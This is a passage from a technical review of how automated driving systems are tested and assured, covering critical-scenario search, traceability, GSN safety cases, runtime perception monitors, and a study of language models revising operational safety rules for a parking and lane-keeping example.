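The line between a fault in the car and another road user's misbehaviour is not always clear. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* holds that a car should tolerate some misbehaviour, and that failing to do so is a weakness of the car. Behaviour beyond that limit takes the car out of its ODD. The review concedes that the limit may be vague, because nobody can define an ODD completely. In a car park, the car should surely tolerate a pedestrian who steps out without looking.

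Whether a crash was avoidable depends on when the car could have begun to avoid it. Zeng and colleagues keep the ego vehicle on its original path until 0.6 seconds after the danger becomes visible, then check whether any response prevents the collision. This is fair when a front car brakes without warning. But when a pedestrian appears 1 metre ahead of the parking car, the same test would class the crash as unavoidable, because braking from that moment could not stop the car in time. A car that had slowed down before reaching the blocked view could have stopped. The parking team should therefore judge avoidability from the start of the run, and allow the alternative car to slow down wherever somebody might be hidden.

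A search can also produce unrealistic scenarios, because it does not inherently favour likely behaviour. Each value may lie within its range even though the combination hardly ever occurs. In the city scenes of Zeng and colleagues, the attackers' accelerations differed from recorded driving by about twice as much as those in the unedited scenes. Some difference is unavoidable because attacks are not typical driving, so it is more useful to ask how often such behaviour occurs.

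The scenario database can help estimate how often a failure would occur. For example, the car might fail only if the hidden pedestrian walks faster than 1.9 metres per second. If walking speeds are normally distributed, with the database's illustrative average of 1.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3, about 2% of pedestrians are that fast. If a hidden pedestrian appears in 2 of every 1,000 trips, a garage with 500 trips a day would have one who walks that fast about every six weeks. The team still has to repair this failure, even though it is unlikely on any one trip.

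### Many failures, one cause

Guided searches tend to return many similar failures because they concentrate on scenarios close to failures already found. For example, the 11 critical scenarios that GLIS found may well all result from a braking distance too short for the speed. A report of 200 failures can therefore describe a single fault.

Testers can reduce repetition during the search. MultiSim replaces some of the weaker tests in each round with random ones. Zeng and colleagues count two scenarios from the same starting scene separately only if the attackers' paths differ by at least 1 metre. But the distance between paths does not reliably show whether two failures have the same cause. The same braking fault can appear in two very different places, and two nearly identical runs can fail for different reasons, such as if the detector missed the pedestrian in one and the brake reacted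 late in the other.

A more reliable method is to sort the failures by the first component that went wrong, repair one cause and rerun all the stored failures. Those that now pass probably shared that cause. The team should then search again, because the repair may have created failures in scenarios that used to pass.

The number of failures also does not directly measure how often the car will fail on the road. GLIS's 11 failures in 70 runs do not imply a 16% failure rate, because the method was designed to search for dangerous values. Even the Halton sequence's 2 failures in 70 runs would estimate a rate only if real values were spread evenly over the same ranges.

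### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds no failures is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose a scenario has two parameters and the car fails only in a region that spans a tenth of the range of each, or 1% of the search space. Seventy random runs would miss that region about half the time. With six parameters, a region spanning a tenth of each range would cover one millionth of the space, and a thousand random runs would have a 0.1% chance of hitting it.

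Guided search does better if robustness falls gradually towards the failure, as it does when a car brakes slightly too late. It has little advantage if the detector fails for one particular posture or pattern of light, because neighbouring runs show no sign of the failure. Masking within the formula can also hide a gradual fall in robustness. Bemporad leaves to future work any guarantee that GLIS converges to the true minimum, and such a guarantee would have little bearing on a search that stops after 70 runs.

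An advantage of random sampling is that, if all n runs pass, the 3/n rule gives an upper confidence bound on the failure rate. The rule does not apply to a guided search, because each run depends on the earlier ones. The team should therefore reserve part of its budget for random runs and report them separately.

A team can also test the search itself by planting a known fault in a copy of the system. For example, an engineer could make a copy of the parking system whose brakes act 0.3 seconds late whenever the pedestrian walks faster than 1.5 metres per second, then run the search on it with the usual budget. If the search misses this fault, finding no failures in the real car is weak evidence that the car has none. If the search finds the fault every time, the team has evidence that it would find similar braking faults, but not that it would find other kinds, such as a detector that overlooks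 children.

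## Keeping requirements, tests and the safety argument in step

Fixing a fault that a search exposes usually affects more than the car's software. To protect the jogger, for example, the parking team might make the emergency brake's distance threshold grow with the closing speed. The formula, the stored test results and the claim that the brake is safe depended on the old threshold, and the team can find all three only if it has recorded these dependencies. Traceability is the set of recorded links from a hazard to a requirement, a formula, a scenario, a test result and a claim in the safety argument.

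The table follows one chain through the parking system. The test result and the changes are illustrative.

| Item | Parking example | A change that calls for a recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The car does not detect a person and hits them | The top speed rises to 30 km/h |
| Safety goal | Within the ODD, no collision with a pedestrian unless the car's speed is zero | The goal now covers animals |
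| Requirement | UC-AVP-05: brake fully if a detected pedestrian is too close in distance and time | New value of D_safety |
| Formula | Whenever `danger` is true, full braking starts within 0.5 s and lasts until the car has practically stopped | New definition of `danger` |
| Logical scenario | Hidden pedestrian, with six parameters inside the ODD's limits | The ODD now includes two-way lanes |
| Test case | Car at 2.5 m/s, second pedestrian steps out 3.5 m ahead, formula as pass criterion | New vehicle model in the simulator |
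| Test result | Pass with detector version 12, trace stored | Detector version 13 |
| Claim | The emergency brake meets its requirement within the ODD | Any of the above |

Engineers can follow the links from a changed requirement to the tests they need to repeat, or from a failed test to the hazard that makes the failure matter. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing practice at several companies, recommends that teams decide which safety claim they need to support and what evidence it requires before they choose scenarios. A team that starts from existing tests may find that none of them is relevant to the claim.

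### Links that decay

People forget to update links between requirements and tests when they maintain them by hand. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (2026) presents a tool that creates these links by scanning the project's files for requirement numbers. If a developer writes "UC-AVP-05" in a marker above a test, the tool links the test to that requirement. After a run, it stores an evidence record with the requirement, the kind of check, the verdict, the time and the location of the results. If a requirement calls for testing but has no linked test, the tool records its status as inconclusive, so the gap appears in the report.

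A marker linking a test to a requirement shows only that somebody intended the test to cover it. A test marked "UC-AVP-05" might check that the software sent a brake command but never measure the deceleration. The link would be intact and the test would pass even if the brakes were worn. Reviewers therefore have to compare the test's content with the requirement at least once, and again whenever either changes.

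Test generators based on language models can make traceability worse. *AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements* (2026), a survey of such generators, reports that the fully generative ones produce no links from requirements to tests. A team developing automated parking could get hundreds of plausible tests with no record of which requirement each one checks.

### Assurance cases and their notation

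The claim at the end of the chain is part of an assurance case. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines an assurance case as "a reasoned and compelling argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system will work as intended in a particular use and environment. An assurance case about safety is also called a safety case.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing such arguments. Its main elements are as follows.

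| Element | Shape | Parking example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The parking system does not hit pedestrians |
| Strategy (how the sub-goals support the goal) | Parallelogram | Argue over each component, then over the whole car |
| Solution (a reference to evidence) | Circle | Results of the hidden-pedestrian tests |
| Context | Rounded box | The ODD of the parking system |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | The garage's map is up to date |

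Arrows connect a goal to its sub-goals and finally to evidence. They may not form a loop, because a claim would then support itself. A hollow diamond marks a goal that the team has not yet developed, so readers can see where the argument is incomplete.

An arrow from a goal to its sub-goals means that the sub-goals together are sufficient, but drawing the arrow does not make this true. A team could draw "no collision with pedestrians" above the six parking requirements, attach solid evidence to each, and follow every rule of the notation, even though meeting all six requirements does not ensure the goal is met. The working group states that using GSN does not show that an argument is true, and recommends that reviewers actively argue against the argument presented.

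Large assurance cases are hard to maintain by hand. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), which includes a case study of a driving system from the British company Wayve, says that an assurance case may need more than 150 subcases. After an update, somebody has to determine which subcases still hold. Several methods use traceability links to do this, but *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) notes that one of these methods still relies on people to remove false alarms.

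### The parking case on the Evidential Tool Bus

Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues (2024) automated part of this work for the parking system in *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*. The Evidential Tool Bus (ETB) is a framework that runs verification tools, stores their results and records which claim each result supports. Companies can each run their own ETB nodes, so a simulation tool and an analysis tool that needs much less computing power can contribute to the same assurance case from different computers.

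The team first drew the argument in a notation similar to GSN and then rewrote it by hand in Datalog, a language of logical rules. The rule for the requirements is short:

```
g2_reqs(Reqs, Specs) :-
  g6_req_validation(Reqs),
  g7_req_formalisation(Reqs, Specs).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and the comma between the two lower lines means "and". Goal G2 therefore holds if G6 (the requirements are valid) and G7 (their translation into formal specifications succeeded) hold. `Reqs` stands for the requirements and `Specs` for the formulas. ETB starts from the top goal, G1, and works down until it reaches goals that a tool can settle. If a step fails, ETB returns that step instead of a finished case.

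The safety argument represents a tool as a predicate, a statement that is true or false for given inputs. For example, the search tool OpenSBT supports G11. A small wrapper program passes the car's software, the formulas and the ODD to OpenSBT, and stores the critical tests and traces that OpenSBT returns.

The table lists the goals in the Datalog rules and what happens to each when a requirement changes.

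| Goal | Subject | Main inputs | After a changed requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Whole argument | All inputs | Directly affected |
| G2 | Requirements | Requirements | Directly affected |
| G6 | Validation of requirements | Requirements | Directly affected |
| G7 | Translation into formulas | Requirements | Directly affected |
| G3 | All components | Components, formulas, ODD, data sets | Indirectly affected |
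| G8 | Object detector | Detector, formulas, ODD, data sets | Indirectly affected |
| G9 | Planner | Planner, formulas | Indirectly affected |
| G10 | Path follower and emergency brake | Both components, formulas | Indirectly affected |
| G4 | Complete car | Software, formulas, ODD | Indirectly affected |
| G11 | Search with OpenSBT | Software, formulas, ODD | Not listed |
| G12 | Security monitoring | Software, formulas | Not listed |
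| G13 | Run-time monitoring and enforcement | Software, formulas | Not listed |

ETB always re-runs the directly affected goals, but it re-runs the indirectly affected ones only if the new results differ from the old. Suppose the team replaces "should" with "shall" in UC-AVP-06. ETB validates and translates the requirements again, but if the formulas come out the same, the evidence for the components can be kept. If the team shortens the braking deadline from 0.5 to 0.4 seconds, a formula changes and the goals that use it need new evidence. These should include G11 to G13, which also take the formulas as input, although Sorokin and colleagues do not list them.

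Such a comparison can miss a real change. If the team changes D_safety in the program that computes `danger`, the text of the emergency brake's formula stays the same, so ETB would not repeat the tests. The rules therefore have to treat that program as an input too. The comparison can also flag evidence unnecessarily, because the rules pass all formulas around as a single item. A new braking deadline marks the planner's evidence as out of date even if no formula about the planner has changed.

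### What the parking case leaves unproved

Sorokin and colleagues state that they did not prove individual claims. In particular, they did not establish how confident a user of OpenSBT can be that a test is critical or that no other failing tests exist. They also did not aim for a complete assurance case, and planned to connect the remaining tools later.

The published code leaves a larger gap because G11 can hold even after a search in which the car repeatedly hit pedestrians. OpenSBT searches for failures, and its evidence for G11 consists of failing tests and their traces. The wrapper runs the tool, stores the files and adds the claim to the database without requiring the list of failures to be empty. The rule therefore establishes only that somebody ran the search. To support a safety claim, it would also need to require, for example, that the team has repaired every failure or shown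 it to be unavoidable.

The same listing also appears to mix up its inputs. The ODD is the third input, but the wrapper reads it from the second, which contains the formulas. If the working version did the same, a change to the ODD would trigger a new search without passing it the new limits. Wrappers therefore need their own tests, such as changing the car's top speed in the ODD and checking that the speeds in the next search change with it.

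*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) adds a measure of confidence to the parking case, but only for the object detector. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each variable's probability depends on the variables that influence it. The network combines the completeness of the training data, the detector's own uncertainty, the adequacy of the tests and current conditions such as rain and light. During a drive, the sensors supply the conditions and the network returns a level of confidence.

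The result depends on probabilities that experts initially estimate, and on how the team measures completeness. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance measure it as the share of samples that show a relevant scenario, which reflects how common the scenario is in the data but not how much it varies. A data set with 10,000 near-identical pictures of one hidden pedestrian would score 100%, while a varied set that also contained empty lanes would score less.

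Planting faults is a more direct way to measure how well the search behind G11 finds them. If OpenSBT finds a planted braking fault in 19 of 20 searches, the team can attach that figure to the claim, with a note that it applies to faults of that kind.

### Monitors and shields on the moving car

Some faults will reach the car park despite all this. Run-time monitors can detect some of them during the drive, and a safety shield overrides the car's unsafe commands. According to the CORDIS report, the tool TEMPEST computes shields from a safety specification. Monitors based on temporal logic need signals such as positions and speeds. Systems that work directly on learned representations of images often lack such signals, according to *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026). In the parking car, the signals come from the object detector,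 so a monitor that relies on the detector's list of objects cannot detect a pedestrian missing from it.

FuzzOD, the monitor that raised the alarm for animals, avoids this with its separate estimate of depth and motion. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *FuzzRisk*, describe a closely related monitor from the same group in more detail:

1. A neural network estimates the distance to every point in the camera image.
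2. The program removes the ground in front of the car, which looks much the same in every image, and draws boxes around nearby objects.
3. It pairs each box with the detector's closest match and measures how far they overlap and how much their distances differ. A box without a match gets the worst possible scores.
4. It averages the scores over all nearby objects and converts them into a risk between 0 and 1. The conversion uses fuzzy logic, in which a value can be partly "high" and partly "medium".
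5. If the risk exceeds 0.5, a shield slows the car.

The program needs no category for "cow" or "dog", because step 2 finds anything that stands out at close range. In a parking simulation with a cow, which the detector had not encountered before, the shield slowed the car and prevented a collision. Liao and colleagues report that the car avoided more than 80% of collisions across their simulations.

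The monitor was also tested on 110 recorded street scenes. In ordinary conditions, the depth method found 382 of the 1,279 objects that the detector had missed, or 30%. In scenes with rare objects, it found 42% of the missed objects. Some of the others may have been too far away to matter, since the method concentrates on near objects. At night, it confirmed only 148 of the 795 objects that the detector had correctly found. Both methods use the same camera, so darkness can weaken them at the same time, whereas a laser or radar sensor would fail for different reasons.

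The averaging in step 4 could mask a failure to detect the hidden pedestrian. If the detector places four of five people near the car perfectly but misses the fifth, the average overlap is 80%, which may not push the risk above 0.5, even though the missed person may be the one in front of the car. Using the worst score among the objects in the car's path would prevent this but would cause more false alarms.

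False alarms matter because a parking car that stops for every reflection blocks the lane. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) therefore weighs the safety gained with another fuzzy monitor against the availability lost.

### From an alarm back to the requirements

Esen and Liao propose retraining after the alarms for animals. This changes the data sets and the detector, which are both inputs in the ETB rules. The team then has to renew the evidence for the detector and the complete car, but can keep the evidence for the planner and the brake if those components are unchanged.

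Retraining alone leaves a gap in the safety argument, because UC-AVP-01 and the safety goal cover only pedestrians. If a later version of the detector stopped recognising dogs, every linked test could still pass. To make the repair last, the team has to add animals to the requirements and tests as well as to the training data.

The old safety argument has a known gap until the new detector is ready. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) holds that the safety argument for a vehicle in service should never be invalid, and uses violated safety indicators to signal when to update it, before an unreasonable risk arises. A garage operator could meet this standard by lowering the speed limit for the cars, or by suspending the service in buildings where people walk their dogs, until the retrained detector has passed its tests.

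### Checking requirements on recorded drives

Problems that trigger no alarm can still show up in the recordings. In *Post-hoc Scenario-based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, Schallau, Schmid and colleagues add formulas for requirements to the tree of driving features that their group had used to measure coverage. A program cuts a recorded drive into segments, determines which scenario each segment contains and evaluates the requirements on it, so nobody has to set up individual tests.

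They tried this on a platoon, a line of vehicles that follow one another and exchange radio messages. Three model cars, each 40 centimetres long, drove 30 laps of an oval track in about 8 minutes, at a target speed of 3 metres per second. The program obtained 673 segments for the second car and 622 for the third.

One requirement was that a car send a message soon after its speed had changed by more than 0.05 metres per second since its last message. It failed 126 times, which exposed a previously unknown bug. The software compared the change in speed with the threshold but did not take its absolute value. A drop from 3.0 to 2.5 metres per second gives −0.5, which is below 0.05, so slowing down never triggered a message. The cars also had to send a message every 0.4 metres, which limited the bug's effect. If a car braked hard at 3 metres per second, the next car would still receive a message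 within about 0.14 seconds, by which time the car in front would have slowed by about 0.4 metres per second.

Another requirement was that the cars never brake harder than 3 metres per second squared. The cars violated this requirement 64 times, mostly in or just before the tighter of the two curves. They entered this curve too fast, swung wide and braked hard to stay on the track. Three times the last car fell too far behind the one ahead and cut across the curve. Each car followed the one ahead without adapting to the shape of the track.

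The two findings need different responses. The missing absolute value is a programming error, because the software did not do what the message standard requires. The problem in the curve is an insufficiency with respect to the ODD, because the controller worked as designed but the design did not suit a track that was supposed to be within its ODD. The developers can make the cars slow down before tight curves, or exclude such curves from the ODD. Without the scenario labels, they would still have had to work out what the 64 hard stops had in common.

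Schallau and colleagues acknowledge that they chose many of the thresholds from experience and that the experiment's motion-capture system supplied far more accurate positions than a real car would have. The method also depends on which situations happen to arise during the drives. Thirty laps brought each car into the tight curve thirty times, but a hidden pedestrian might appear only once in 500 parking trips.

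Stored drives are enough to recheck a revised formula but not a revised detector, because they show only how the car behaved with the old detector. The team can run the new detector on the stored images, but this will not show whether the car would have braked earlier.

### Fitting the rule to the behaviour

Specification mining can also suggest changes to the rules by searching traces for conditions that separate good runs from bad ones. Esen and Liao name HyTeM as the tool for this in the parking platform, and use the traces to update both the requirements and the ODD. If every collision in a set of simulations happened at more than 2.2 metres per second, mining might produce that speed as the new limit.

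A condition mined from data describes that data and may have no physical basis. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance used decision trees, which split data at threshold values, to refine the ODD of the parking system from simulation traces. One of their published rules, for a low sun angle, places conditions inside the ODD if the vehicle lighting is at most 60.48 lux and outside if it is brighter. Nothing suggests that brighter lights make a pedestrian harder to detect. Two other published rules contradict each other, because a car at 60 km/h in light rain can be both inside and outside the ODD. A solver would find this contradiction, but a person has to catch the problem with the lighting rule because that rule is logically consistent.

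Mining is most dangerous when the proposed change would make a fault meet the requirement. Suppose the parking car is supposed to start braking within 0.5 seconds but takes 0.8 seconds in many runs. A program that fits the rule to the traces would propose a limit of 0.8 seconds. All the runs would then pass, and the requirement, formula and test results would agree. But the car would be no safer, because at 2.5 metres per second it would still travel 0.75 metres further before braking than the original limit allows.

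Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues tested language models on this kind of revision in *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (2026). An operational rule here predicts from a run's inputs whether the run will pass or fail. If a rule predicts a pass and the car fails, the program looks for the smallest change to the inputs that turns the failure into a pass. A language model receives both sets of inputs and proposes a revised rule in a fixed grammar. The program then checks the proposed rule against the recorded runs and the other rules, and prompts the model again if the rule fails these checks.

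The experiment used a controller that keeps a simulated car in its lane. One existing rule conflicted with 27 of 198 randomly generated runs. Eight language model variants each revised the rule and reduced the conflicts to zero.

This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the program counted disagreements on the same 198 runs it had used for the revision. Zero disagreements on 198 new runs would have put the true disagreement rate below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. The old runs give no such bound, since a rule with enough conditions can fit any finite set of runs. A rule can also avoid disagreements by applying less often, because Gaaloul and colleagues count a run as inconclusive if the rule's condition is false.

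Gaaloul and colleagues explain the method with an example in which the rule fits the data but makes little sense. The original rule predicts a pass if the car in front is less than 5 metres away and the ego vehicle is moving. A run at 4.2 metres fails and one at 4.0 metres passes, so the revised rule predicts a pass below 4.1 metres. They correctly describe the revised rule as more restrictive, but only the closest distances now count as safe, which is the opposite of what an engineer thinking about collisions would conclude.

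Expert ratings and token counts showed large differences between models that the count of disagreements did not show. The table gives some of the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. Validity measures whether the conditions are based on the ODD and the data, and restraint measures how little the model changed.

| Model | Validity | Clarity of explanation | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
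| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek DeepThinking | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the clearest explanation for the least valid of these rules. Gaaloul and colleagues observed more generally that models that made more changes also justified them in more detail, so a persuasive explanation is a poor reason to accept a revision. Some models added limits with no basis in the ODD, for example by turning "greater than 0" into "between 0 and 8". Such limits can exclude conditions in which the car has to work. DeepSeek DeepThinking returned a rule with an extra pair of brackets, which broke the required format. These models date from 2025, and stronger ones may make fewer such mistakes, but they would still be prone to fitting their rules to the runs they are given.

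The study's main safeguard is to keep the safety requirement and the ODD fixed. Only the operational rule may change, and Gaaloul and colleagues treat the new version as a hypothesis about where the car is safe, not as permission to widen the car's limits. In the parking example, the car that brakes after 0.8 seconds would therefore still fail, and a model could at most predict more accurately when it fails.

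This conflicts with the loop of Esen and Liao, in which the requirements and the ODD may be changed in response to traces. Never changing either would be too strict, because they are sometimes wrong, as the requirement was in the jogger case. A sensible compromise is to use mining to find possible changes, but to require a reason for each that does not come from the traces, such as a braking calculation or a hazard that the analysis had missed. The team should then test the new version on runs that were not used to propose it.

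### Reopening a claim after release

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework that connects the safety argument to events after release. Engineers attach tags to the goals in a GSN diagram. For the parking system, the tags on the object detector's goal could specify FuzzOD as the monitor, a minimum confidence of 0.95 and the estimated cost of new evidence. If the monitor detects a violation or confidence falls below the minimum, the goal reopens. The team then classifies the affected goals as valid, invalid or uncertain, and decides whether each needs a proof, a simulation or a manual review.

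The cost estimates help to plan this work, since repeating a simulation may take an hour and collecting images of animals may take several weeks. Abeywickrama and colleagues rank goals by safety as well as cost, which is important because the expensive evidence may matter most.

So far they have built only the part for use before release, and have demonstrated it on the design of a robot that inspects nuclear stores. Whenever an engineer saves a changed formula, a plugin runs a model checker (a program that examines every state a model can reach) and redraws the argument with the new results. Engineers still add the tags by hand, and the monitors that would reopen goals are future work.

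One of the robot's formulas does not match its description, and automatic updating cannot repair that. According to the description, warning-level radiation always makes the robot switch to a cautious mode. The formula requires only that, at some moment, the radiation is at warning level and the robot is in that mode, so a robot that reacted to one warning and ignored the next could satisfy it. The plugin would update the verdict after every change but leave the mismatch in place, because it does not compare the formula with its description.
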